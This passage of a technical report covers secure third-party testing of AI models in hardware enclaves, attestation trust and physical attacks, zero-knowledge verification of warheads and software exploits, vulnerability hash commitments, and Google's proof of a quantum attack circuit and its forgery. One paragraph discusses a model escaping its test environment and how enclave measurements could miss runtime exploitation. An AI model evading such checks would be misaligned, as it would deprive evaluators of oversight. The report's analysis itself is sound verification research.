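The technical report, Google DeepMind's announcement and OpenMined's account give no scores for either test, though posts by AVERI and MLCommons may include some. The pilots are therefore evidence that organisations will accept the arrangement even when it carries risks for them, but they provide very little information about Gemini. All of this evidence comes from participants, and the technical report's 30 authors work for Google, AVERI, OpenMined, MLCommons or the Singapore institute.

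The pilot's division of secrets is awkward for a developer with a hazardous finding, because the evaluator received the model's answers and the developer didn't know what they said. If one of those answers had been a workable attack, AVERI would have had a dangerous document to protect, and Google would have depended on AVERI to tell it about the problem. If a program can grade the answers, the two sides could, for example, have it do so inside the enclave, release only the score and delete the rest.

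A double-blind test would also stop a developer from staging such a finding by training its model on the answers, because the developer would not have seen the questions. The developer could still train the model heavily on the general subject, but then the model would really have the ability, and the dispute would be about how the model acquired it.

### What the 2026 team could not check

Trask and colleagues are frank about where the pilot fell short of their design.

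They had planned to run Gemini using only public operations, so that the evaluators could read the code or check it against the approved list. Removing Google's proprietary code was too much work, so some of the code that ran the model went unexamined. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The unexamined code could in principle have altered answers or mishandled the prompts, though nothing suggests that it did.

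The enclave's operating system also lacked a reproducible build. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the process that compiles it. But each build uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce the same file and compare hashes. An evaluator has to trust that the published measurement matches the published code.

Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so an evaluator who suspected Google of reading the prompts would have depended on Google for part of the evidence that it hadn't.

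The report puts the extra computation at under 5%, a figure taken from a 2023 post on Nvidia's technical blog rather than from the team's own measurements. The true overhead could be somewhat higher and still be far below the factor of 50 for zero-knowledge proofs.

The pilot was also small. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 of them just to hold the weights. Trask and colleagues expect future tests to need clusters of enclaves that communicate over encrypted connections. OpenMined warned in its 2024 write-up that such clusters could leak information about a model through the timing of messages between GPUs, even if nobody could read the messages.

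They also speculate that enclaves could help with tests of more capable models. If a model tried to alter its own weights or escape its test environment, they write, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. This seems optimistic, because the measurements cover software as the enclave loads it, and some processors take them only at launch. A model that exploited a flaw in approved software while that software was running might leave every measurement unchanged.

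### An audit with a public record

Trask and colleagues designed their system mainly for two parties who want to keep secrets from each other. The system in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) also produces a record for everyone else.

The developer and the auditor check the enclave's attestation, then send in the encrypted weights, test questions and marking code. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement containing a single overall result and hashes of the model, the test and the code, and publishes the statement in a public log. The public can later talk to the model inside another enclave, which loads the weights only if their hash matches the one in the log. This would catch a company that passed an audit with one model and served another.

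In an optional earlier stage of the design, an enclave converts the full model into a smaller one with less precise weights and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two models. This could also help with zero-knowledge proofs. If a developer made the integer version of a secret model inside an enclave, the signed statement would show outsiders which model the integer version came from, although the proof would then also depend on the chip.

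Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered academic questions, summarizing and toxic conversations. Because Amazon's enclaves ran only on ordinary processors and had limited memory, they compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each.

| | Enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, GPU |
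|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on academic questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues' summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the ordinary processor without the enclave. With the enclave, the prices in the table put the cost at about 48 times that of a GPU. Most of the increase comes from running without a GPU, and the enclave then roughly doubles the cost because it needs a larger machine. At 1.84 tokens a second, generating a million tokens would take more than six days. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave that includes a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. The scores also differ because the GPU ran the model at higher precision.

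### Whom an outsider has to trust

A cloud customer usually relies on the hardware manufacturer and the cloud company not to conspire against it. According to Trask and colleagues, a customer can be very confident in the enclave if it believes the two companies have too little reason to collude. That is harder to believe when the cloud company is also the model's developer, as it was in August 2026.

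| Party | What outsiders trust it to do | In the AVERI test |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Protect the secret keys, leave out back doors and fix flaws | Intel and Nvidia |
| Cloud operator | Keep people from tampering with the server | Google |
| Attestation service | Sign and check reports honestly | Google |
| Developer | Load the model it named, and hide nothing harmful in its code | Google |
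| Evaluator | Write a meaningful test and mark it fairly | AVERI, with MLCommons's prompts |

Enclaves usually remove the need to trust the cloud operator. Here, users still had to trust Google, because it helped verify the attestation and its operating system wasn't reproducible. Even so, AVERI's decision to go ahead seems reasonable for a pilot, since Google had little to gain from spying on a few safety prompts for a lightweight model and would have been embarrassed if caught. The incentives would be different for a test that decided whether a company or its competitors had to stop work on their best models.

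Trust in the chip makers is harder to avoid. The AMD primer lists what a user of AMD's enclaves takes on faith, including three things an outsider can't check: that the company didn't build a back door into the chip, that it keeps its master keys safe and that its security firmware has no exploitable flaws.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can rely on whichever one they trust. This makes results harder to fake but secrets easier to steal. Suppose there are three kinds of enclave and each has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the others. An attacker would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of breaking all three, which is needed to fake every result, but about a 14% chance of breaking at least one, which is enough to steal the weights. A developer with a dangerous model might well refuse that risk. Real failures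 aren't independent, since a single line of attack in 2025 affected more than one manufacturer.

### Physical access to the server

In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract secrets from its enclaves, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with one of those keys could forge an attestation for software that had never run. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000, which puts the attacks within reach of any company that owns a server.

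Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist this kind of tampering. Their enclaves protect against hostile software and simpler physical attacks, such as copying the contents of memory. AMD's newer firmware also checks for one related kind of tampering when the machine starts, and the attestation records that the check has finished.

The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks makes sense for someone who rents a machine in a large, guarded data centre, because an attacker would first have to get into the building. It doesn't make sense for a developer that tests its own model on its own servers and wants the public to believe the result. The developer already has physical access to the servers, so if it wanted to fake or hide a hazardous finding, it would be the kind of attacker that the manufacturers exclude.

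Some attacks don't need physical access. Rezabek and colleagues cite research in which the software a cloud operator uses to manage customers' machines could extract information from enclaves.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the two best-known physical attacks from 2025 to the way current processors encrypt memory. Fixing this would take a new generation of chips, and servers already running would stay vulnerable. In the meantime, machines in well-guarded data centres are safer, and *TEE Anchor* proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the manufacturer's.

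An attestation shows what software is running but not where, so a dishonest operator could claim to use a reputable data centre while running everything on a server in its own office. Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's attestation with a signature from a separate security chip, whose certificate comes from the cloud company. Together these show that the enclave ran on one of that company's machines. The researchers built a version on Google's cloud with Intel processors and proved, under stated assumptions, that it prevents an operator from mixing reports from different machines.

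The most important assumption here is that the cloud company is a neutral third party that would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by cheating. This is true for many customers, but in the Gemini test, proof of location would have shown that the machine was in a building controlled by the company AVERI was testing.

A developer could use another company's data centre, so that both sides rely on a third party with less at stake. The developer would have to trust that company with its weights, because the attacks that can fake an attestation can also steal data. Neutral companies may also be scarce, since the largest cloud providers either develop advanced AI themselves or have invested heavily in companies that do. An inspector could stand next to the server instead, but then the result would depend on the inspector as much as on the enclave.

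Governments still treat much of this as research. In January 2026 the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) invited ideas for a joint programme between its technology ministry, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. The topics included enclaves that better resist leaks and attestation that covers everything from hardware to model weights. In March, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined to work on confidential tests of AI models. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) mentions national security as one reason for keeping such tests secret, but doesn't announce a test.

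### What the public can check afterwards

AVERI needed the attestation before the test, to decide whether to send its prompts. Members of the public have no secrets at risk, but they later want to know whether the announced result is genuine. An attestation doesn't automatically show this, because a report on the software running when the enclave started doesn't contain a score the enclave calculated an hour later.

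For outsiders to check the score, the enclave has to sign it together with hashes of the model and the test, and someone has to publish the signed statement. Schnabl and colleagues' system does both. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar dated record for public agencies that use AI to help judge grant applications, linking the applicant's original document, the version that the model read, the model, the scoring rules and the result. An appeals board could then confirm that the agency used the declared model and didn't alter the application, but Bicakci stresses that the board couldn't confirm that the evaluation was fair.

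The technical report on the Gemini tests describes checks by the two parties but mentions no public record. A reader who wants to know whether AVERI really tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has to trust the participants.

With a published record, a reader could check the manufacturer's signature and, if the builds were reproducible, compile the software and compare its measurements with those in the record. They could also see that the score belongs to a particular pair of hashes. The record wouldn't cover marks that human graders gave outside the enclave, as AVERI's staff did, or runs that nobody published. A developer that hosted the enclave could keep testing until it got a result it liked, unless each run also needed the evaluator's approval or the log recorded every run when it started.

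The record could also lose its value later, because someone who extracts a chip's signing key in 2028 can sign a false report and date it 2026. A public log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones helps, since a report that was in the log in 2026 can't have been forged with a key stolen in 2028. A zero-knowledge proof that relies only on hashes avoids this problem because it has no signing key to steal.

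Finally, the public needs to know which model the hash refers to. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, people learn this by using the model, since the enclave that answers them will load only the audited weights. When a developer has paused a model, the public can't use it, and so can't link the hash to it this way. The developer could invite a second evaluator to run a different secret test in another enclave, and the log would show whether both evaluators had tested the same weights.

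## How have dangerous secrets been verified in other fields?

People in other fields have also had to prove claims whose details would be harmful to publish. Physicists have looked for ways to show inspectors that a nuclear warhead is real without revealing its design. Security researchers have proved that a program has a serious flaw without saying where it is, and some publish a hash of a flaw report months before the report itself. Each method depends on some condition that the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

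### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed weapons, which inspectors can verify by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty on stored warheads, or on warheads waiting to be dismantled, would be harder to check, because a country could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. A scan detailed enough to expose a fake would also reveal how a real warhead is built.

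The older solution is an information barrier, a machine that measures the warhead, hides the measurement and shows only a green or red light. The host country usually keeps the machine and could rig it to show green, but it also has to worry that the inspectors have hidden a device inside to record the measurement.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, proposes a test in which nobody records the secret data. It explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice and finds that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag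 into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice had tried to cheat by preparing one unequal pair, Bob would have had a nine in ten chance of finding it.

In the warhead version, neutrons replace the marbles. The host puts the object between a neutron source and a set of detectors, and the number of neutrons that reach each detector depends on the material in the way. Those counts would form a picture of the warhead, so the host loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of that picture. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, developed the method with calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then tested it with real neutrons in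 *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, and they have no electronics to tamper with. Suppose a detector collects 1,200 bubbles when nothing stands in front of it and 500 when the genuine object does. The host secretly preloads it with 700 bubbles. When the inspector tests an identical object, the detector gains about 500 more and ends at 1,200. Every other detector also ends at about 1,200, whatever part of the object it faces, so the inspector sees a uniform picture that she could have predicted before the test. If a fake adds 650 bubbles at that spot instead, the total is 1,350, and the inspector can see that something is wrong.

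Random variation could also reveal the secret. A count that averages 500 typically varies by about 22 from one test to the next, and a count that averages 1,200 varies by about 35. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the other 500 would vary, and an inspector who saw enough tests could work out the 500 from the spread. The host therefore makes the preload with neutrons too, so that the preload also varies and the total spread is about 35.

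A dishonest host could load the detectors with the negative of a fake, so that the fake also produces a blank picture. To prevent this, the host prepares a set of detectors for each object, one of which everyone accepts as genuine, and the inspector chooses at random which set goes with which object. With one genuine object and one fake, a dishonest host escapes detection half the time. Repeating the test five times reduces that chance to 1 in 32, which Glaser (2015) gives in a set of slides as 95% confidence.

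A single round is more likely to catch cheating when it includes more objects. Philippe and colleagues consider ten objects, nine of them fake, and assume that the detectors miss a mismatch 10% of the time. The host escapes detection in 19% of cases, a rate they think might be low enough to deter cheating. A host who is caught also reveals some of the secret, because the bubble counts then depend on the difference between the fake and the real design.

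### What the 2016 experiment showed

Philippe and colleagues used no nuclear material. Their "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood, and they tested it from one direction at one neutron energy. They recorded the result with seven detectors, adding up ten exposures to reach about 1,200 bubbles per detector.

An identical set of cubes produced the expected blank picture. The researchers then tested four fakes. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing a steel cube all showed up clearly. The fourth fake, which replaced one steel cube with aluminium, was harder to detect. Its p-value was 0.013, meaning that an identical object would produce a result at least that unusual about once in 77 tests. The researchers suggested using a stricter criterion or repeating the test for differences this small.

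The inspector may count bubbles, but she must not measure how radioactive the detectors have become, presumably because that could help her estimate the preload. This resembles the timing problem in FlashProve, where the mathematics hides the weights but the equipment might leak them.

A later experiment, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. The host adds an undisclosed filter to the beam, and the inspector measures the object and filter together. The inspector still learns an upper limit on the object's mass, so the method isn't perfectly zero-knowledge. The researchers calculate that a filter containing one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make the limit too loose to be useful.

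### Why the inspector needs a genuine warhead

These tests show only that objects match, so ten identical fakes would all pass. At least one object must therefore be known to be a genuine warhead, which researchers call the reference or "golden" warhead. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013).

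No neutron test in the scheme can establish that the reference warhead is genuine. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking it from an active missile or other delivery system that the inspector picks. This is a sensible choice, since a country that put fakes on its own missiles would weaken its deterrent, and it wouldn't know in advance which missile the inspector would choose. The inspectors then have to track that warhead continuously, because the host could swap it for a fake between visits.

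The inspection method is still experimental. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) noted that decades of research had not yet produced a fully worked-out protocol.

### Proving that a program has a flaw

Someone who finds a serious software flaw faces a similar problem. Telling everyone helps attackers, but telling only the software's maker lets it ignore the report. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that proves in zero knowledge that a program has a flaw. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work, and the system can write its output in the format of SIEVE, DARPA's research programme on zero-knowledge proofs.

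The program's code is public, and the witness is the exploit, an input that sets off the flaw. Cheesecloth translates the program into instructions for a very simple imaginary computer. The prover runs it on the exploit and records the state of that computer after every step. The proof then shows that:

- each state follows from the one before it, according to the program's instructions
- whenever the program reads from memory, it gets the value it last wrote there
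- at some point the program does something that counts as a flaw, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for it

To check memory with little computation, the prover sorts all the reads and writes by address and time, so that each read comes right after the write it depends on. The prover also shows that the sorted list contains exactly the same entries as the original.

The definition of a flaw has to exclude faked flaws. Programs request blocks of memory as they run, and Cheesecloth lets the prover decide where each block goes because some errors appear only with certain layouts. A cheating prover could make two blocks overlap, so that an ordinary write to one would look like an illegal write to the other. The proof therefore checks that blocks never overlap.

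Proving that a program leaks information is harder. Standard security tools mark secret data and follow it through the program, but they raise false alarms. For example, if a function returns "true" whatever the password is, its answer reveals nothing, but many tools would flag it as secret because the program used the password to compute it. A false alarm is only a nuisance to a programmer looking for mistakes, but it would make a proof worthless. Cheesecloth avoids false alarms by reporting a leak only when secret data has demonstrably reached someone who shouldn't have it, though this means it misses many real leaks.

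### What it cost

Cuéllar and colleagues tested Cheesecloth on flaws in three programs: GRIT, which converts images for the Game Boy Advance; FFmpeg, which handles audio and video in browsers and media players; and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections. The OpenSSL flaw, Heartbleed, was discovered in 2014 and let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory.

| Program | Size of the code | Steps proved | Time | Data exchanged |
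|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 3,000 instructions | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg | 24,000 instructions | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 340,000 instructions | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

They ran these proofs on a 128-core server. Earlier systems were much more limited. According to Cuéllar and colleagues, Reverie could prove exploits that ran for up to 51,000 cycles on a small microprocessor, and another system, Stack, was evaluated on snippets of at most 50 lines of code.

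The OpenSSL proof took about a tenth of a second per step. An ordinary processor would run 1.3 million simple instructions in about a thousandth of a second, so the proof was roughly 100 million times slower. By comparison, proving a language model's answer takes tens of times as much computation as producing it. Newer methods and GPUs account for some of this gap. But a language model also does the same enormous matrix products whatever the input, and sumcheck handles those efficiently. An ordinary program jumps between instructions in an order that would reveal to an attacker where the flaw is. The proof has to hide that order, so many steps must allow for instructions that the program didn't run.

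Some of the work, such as loading a public configuration, doesn't involve the exploit, so both sides can do it openly before the proof starts. For OpenSSL, this cut the proof from 25 million steps to 1.3 million. Cuéllar and colleagues expect that more automation of this kind could make the system much faster.

### What the software proofs leave out

All three flaws were already public, and fixes were widely available. The experiments therefore showed that the proofs work on real programs, but not that it would be safe to publish a proof about a flaw attackers didn't know. In 2026, Google went further and used a zero-knowledge proof for a dangerous quantum-computing result that it kept secret.

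The public statement in any zero-knowledge proof can help attackers. Anyone checking the Heartbleed proof would learn which version of OpenSSL was vulnerable, that it leaked user data and roughly how many steps the leak took. They would also see where Cuéllar and colleagues had marked passwords as secret and network messages as public. These hints would have narrowed an attacker's search, even though the proof doesn't mention the heartbeat messages that gave the flaw its name. Cuéllar and colleagues say researchers still need a formal way to measure how much such statements reveal.

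The Cheesecloth proofs are also interactive, so they convince only the verifier who took part. A company could use one to persuade a software maker to fix a flaw, but not to persuade the public that the flaw exists.

The proof also doesn't show how much harm a flaw could do. A program can check whether a write went out of bounds, but not whether an attacker could use it to take over a computer. Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg that lets an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. A valid proof of that flaw could still alarm people more than it should.

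### Publishing a hash now and the document later

A hash commitment takes far less work than either of these methods, but a short document needs a random value added before hashing. Suppose a one-line report names a project, a function and a type of error. With 500 projects, 10,000 functions in each and 20 types of error, a laptop could hash all 100 million possible reports within minutes. If the owner adds 128 random bits and keeps them secret until the document is published, an attacker who guessed the report correctly would still need to try about 10<sup>38</sup> random values to confirm it. The random value also stops someone with a leaked copy of the document from using the hash to check that the copy is authentic.

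The 15 hashes in Carlini and colleagues' April 2026 post covered reports and working exploits for flaws in web browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries, a smartphone's lock screen and software that runs virtual machines. The post set a deadline for releasing each document, 135 days after Anthropic reported the flaw to the software's maintainers. The post doesn't mention including a random value in the hashes. Leaving one out would probably do no harm here, since nobody is likely to guess a long report or a complete exploit word for word.

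Carlini and colleagues say that a hash can't later be matched to a different document because it is hard to work backwards from a hash to its contents. That difficulty alone doesn't prevent cheating, because someone could write two documents in advance and keep adjusting them until their hashes matched. With the 224-bit hashes in the post, this would take about 2<sup>112</sup> attempts, far more than anyone could make.

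In mid-July the post still showed all 15 hashes and none of the documents. The deadline had not yet passed for any flaw that Anthropic had reported since early March.

Anthropic has since extended the practice to thousands of flaws, and its public dashboard listed 7,349 hashes by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Each entry starts with only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has reported the flaw, and the project and type of flaw after the disclosure deadline. The dashboard's main page has no worked example of a document that matches its hash, and it doesn't link the new list to the 15 hashes from April. Readers can't compare the two lists themselves because the new one uses a longer version of the hash function. To check a hash, they also need the exact file that Anthropic hashed, since a public security notice describes the same flaw in different words.

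### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash can establish a document's text and date, but not whether its contents are true. The date is only as reliable as the record of when the hash appeared. The dashboard's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own files, and Anthropic says it can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. An outsider's saved copy of the page would give a sceptic better evidence of the date.

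Outside security firms hired by Anthropic reviewed 6,376 of the software flaws it reported and confirmed that 94.2% of them were real. Developers of the affected software have patched 629. These figures come from Anthropic, but the patches are public, so others can check them.

Someone could also publish hashes of a hundred speculative reports and later open only the ones that turned out to be right. Anthropic's ledger guards against this by marking withdrawn entries instead of deleting them, so readers can see how many claims Anthropic dropped and how many it confirmed.

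### The condition behind each method

The neutron test needs a reference object, the software proof needs a mechanical test of success, and the hash works only if the secret will eventually be safe to disclose.

Inspectors can do without a reference warhead if both countries agree on a list of properties that any real warhead must have. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a system, which checked for plutonium, a minimum mass and an isotope mix within set limits. But as Glaser and colleagues point out, once the countries have agreed on the thresholds, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass. Inspectors therefore have to trust that the list captures what makes a warhead real, instead of trusting a reference warhead.

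If no program can recognize a software flaw, such as a login page that lets in the wrong people, the researcher who found it can publish a hash and wait for the fix. But outsiders then get no evidence during the months when the flaw is most dangerous, and the software's maker can still ignore the report until the deadline.

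## What happened when Google proved a dangerous quantum result without publishing it?

In March 2026 Google Quantum AI announced a much more efficient way to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin. It published how much computing the attack requires, along with a zero-knowledge proof, but kept the method secret. Unlike the earlier proofs of software flaws, this one covered a new result that its discoverers considered too dangerous to publish in full. It is probably the closest anyone has come to proving a hazardous finding in public.

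A Bitcoin owner has a private key, which is a secret number, and a public key that software calculates from it. The software adds a fixed point on a curve named secp256k1 to itself the number of times given by the private key, using a special rule for adding points. This is quick, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out the private key from the public one. A quantum computer far larger than today's could do it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, and whoever ran it could sign payments as the owner.

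How soon a quantum computer could be big enough to break elliptic-curve cryptography depends partly on the quantum circuit, the fixed list of operations the computer carries out. These circuits are unrelated to the ones in zero-knowledge proofs. The two main requirements are the number of logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and the number of Toffoli gates, which are slow basic operations that largely determine the running time. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported an attack that needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and a variant that needs 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The fastest earlier design used about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine of the kind Google builds, with fewer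 than 500,000 physical qubits, could find a private key 9 to 12 minutes after its owner revealed the public key. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to divert a payment before it is recorded.

Google's team had openly published its earlier circuits for breaking RSA, another widely used type of cryptography. This time, Babbush and colleagues argued that a detailed design could help attackers before owners of vulnerable systems had time to replace their cryptography. Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw usually withhold the details for a few months while somebody fixes it. Replacing a whole blockchain's cryptography takes much longer, and nobody can upgrade coins whose owners have lost their keys.

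But defenders needed to know what resources an attack would require, since an estimate that was too high might persuade them to wait. Babbush and colleagues also worried about publishing an estimate without evidence. A cryptocurrency has value only while people trust it, so an unsupported warning could itself do damage. A proof would let sceptics check the estimate.

In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), who found the improvement at Google in 2025, says the proof was a compromise. He had planned to publish the circuits as usual but met objections. He writes that he was easily persuaded to publish a zero-knowledge proof instead because he had always wanted to publish one.

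### The exact claim

The proof covers one part of the attack, a circuit that adds two points on the curve. Google claims to have a circuit that matches a published hash, stays within the limits below, and adds points correctly on 9,024 test inputs. A hash function derives these inputs from the circuit itself.

| | Low-qubit circuit | Low-gate circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits, at most | 1,175 | 1,425 |
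| Non-Clifford gates, at most | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Operations of all kinds, at most | 17 million | 17 million |
| Test inputs, all answered correctly | 9,024 | 9,024 |

The non-Clifford gates here are Toffoli gates and a closely related gate that needs about the same resources. The circuit skips some of them on some inputs, so the gate count is an average over the tests.

The proof doesn't cover the arithmetic that gets from this component to the whole attack. The attack consists almost entirely of 28 point additions, each of which also needs a table lookup that uses 196,608 gates. For the low-qubit circuit, that makes 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates. The lookup also adds 16 qubits, for a total of 1,191. Both figures fit within the announced 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates. A reader has to accept this step separately, but other researchers had used the same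 method for years.

Babbush and colleagues admit that even this statement showed they ran ordinary logic on a quantum computer and processed the secret number in blocks of bits. They expected neither fact to surprise an attacker.

### Why an ordinary computer could check it

Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits, but they can simulate a circuit for point addition, because point addition is an ordinary calculation with one right answer. The attack needs the quantum computer to do this calculation for a huge number of inputs at once, but a tester can try the inputs one at a time.

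Google also limited its circuits to a class it called "kickmix". These circuits use logic gates that can run backwards, a kind of measurement that clears temporary memory, and a correction for the measurement's side effects. Starting from a single input, a kickmix circuit is never in more than a few possible states at once, so an ordinary computer can simulate it step by step. The tester then calculates the correct sum with normal software and compares it with the circuit's output. Checking the result therefore required neither a quantum computer nor an expert's opinion.

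The circuit doesn't have to be right every time, because Shor's algorithm tolerates some mistakes. Babbush and colleagues therefore set out to show that it is right on at least 99% of inputs. If it were wrong on more than 1%, its chance of passing one random test would be below 0.99, and its chance of passing all of them would be below:

0.99<sup>9,024</sup> ≈ 2<sup>−130</sup>

Each test multiplies the chance by 0.99, or about 2<sup>−0.0145</sup>, and 9,024 × 0.0145 is about 130.

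The calculation assumes that Google couldn't pick the tests. The Fiat–Shamir method ensures this by deriving the test points from a hash of the circuit. Any change to the circuit changes all the tests, so somebody with a bad circuit would need about 2<sup>130</sup> attempts to find a version that passed by luck.

Smaller error rates are much easier to hide. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender et al., 2026) describes a later public contest in which more than 100 people competed to design a better point-addition circuit under the same type of test. Contestants could get a new set of tests by adding operations with no net effect, such as flipping a qubit twice. A circuit that is wrong on one input in 1,000 passes about one set in 8,300, so about 20,000 retries would usually find a set with no mistakes. Passing all 9,024 tests therefore isn't evidence of a perfect circuit, though this doesn't undermine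 Google's claim, which allows for errors of up to 1%.

### Turning the test into a proof

Google wrote the test as an ordinary program and ran it inside SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine from the company Succinct. Like Cheesecloth, SP1 proves that a simple imaginary processor followed a given program correctly. The secret circuit is the program's private input. The program:

1. hashes the circuit and publishes the hash
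2. derives the 9,024 tests from the circuit
3. simulates the circuit on each test, compares the answers and counts the gates
4. stops with an error if the circuit exceeds any of the limits

The program takes billions of processor steps. SP1 splits them into pieces of about four million steps and proves each piece. It then repeatedly combines the proofs, by proving that it has checked them, until one remains. SP1's hash-based proofs don't fully hide the private input, so the last step wraps the result in Groth16, a SNARK that does hide it and is only a few hundred bytes long.

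The proof that a large enough quantum computer would be dangerous uses Groth16, which depends on elliptic curves, so such a computer could forge it. Babbush and colleagues point out this irony. The weakness doesn't matter while no such computer exists, but the proof will eventually stop being evidence of anything.

Anyone can check the proof with a verification key, a short value calculated from the compiled program. A successful check means that somebody ran this program on some input and it finished without an error. It doesn't show whether the program tests the right thing, so a sceptic also has to read the program.

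Even interested readers struggled to understand what the proof showed. In the comments on *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, a post by the quantum-computing researcher Scott Aaronson, one reader complained that Google had published only the hash of an unknown circuit, which added nothing to anyone's knowledge. Gidney and another commenter explained that the proof ties the hash to a circuit that passed the tests, and the reader was persuaded. A developer trying to convince the general public could expect to explain this many times.

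### A forged proof

About two weeks after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published an openly false result that appeared to beat Google's, with a proof that passed Google's own verification. Its *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* reports a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Zero Toffoli gates is an absurd figure for this calculation, but the same trick would have worked for any number, so a forger who wanted to deceive people could have picked a believable one.

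SP1 and Groth16 had worked as intended, but Google's checking program had two kinds of flaws. It did not check that the circuit file was in the right format, so a malformed file could make it miscount the gates. It also did not enforce the rule that every logic step in a quantum circuit must be reversible. The forged "circuit" could therefore do things no quantum computer can do, which makes the problem far easier. The proof correctly showed that the program had finished without an error, but the program should have rejected the input.

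Trail of Bits presumes that Google turned off some of the programming language's safety checks to reduce computation, because a zero-knowledge virtual machine has to prove every step, including each run of a check that runs millions of times. The format check may have been left out for the same reason. If so, the amount of computation that proving takes encourages people to leave out the checks that make a proof trustworthy.

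Google patched the program. The revised paper, dated 17 April, has a different verification key from the one Trail of Bits used, so the forged proof doesn't pass against it. Trail of Bits said the flaws didn't affect Google's scientific claims, and Google's circuits turned out to be plausible. But Trail of Bits describes its forgery as cryptographically indistinguishable from a real proof, so for about two weeks outsiders couldn't have told from the published evidence whether Google had such a circuit.

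The revision also changed the hashes of the circuits, because Google had switched to hashing the circuit files directly. Babbush and colleagues say the circuits are the same, but outsiders can't confirm this because nothing public connects the old hashes to the new ones. This matters little here, since the new proof doesn't depend on the old one, but it would matter more for a claim that depends on when somebody made a commitment.

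Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs redistribute trust rather than remove the need for it. Readers of an ordinary paper rely on physicists to judge the circuit, while readers of Google's proof rely on the programming language, the compiler, the proof system and whoever reviewed the checking program. Expertise in quantum computing wouldn't have been enough to find these flaws. The software security specialist who found them says he could do so only because Google had published the simulator with thorough instructions.

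### The secret lasted two months

In early June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published the design and code for circuits about as efficient as Google's. The circuits, described in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), use about 1.5% more qubits and roughly a tenth fewer gates.

| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Design public? |
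|---|---|---|---|
| Google, low-qubit | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, low-qubit | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Google, low-gate | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, low-gate | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| ECDSA.Fail, best score by 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 million | Yes |
| ECDSA.Fail, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

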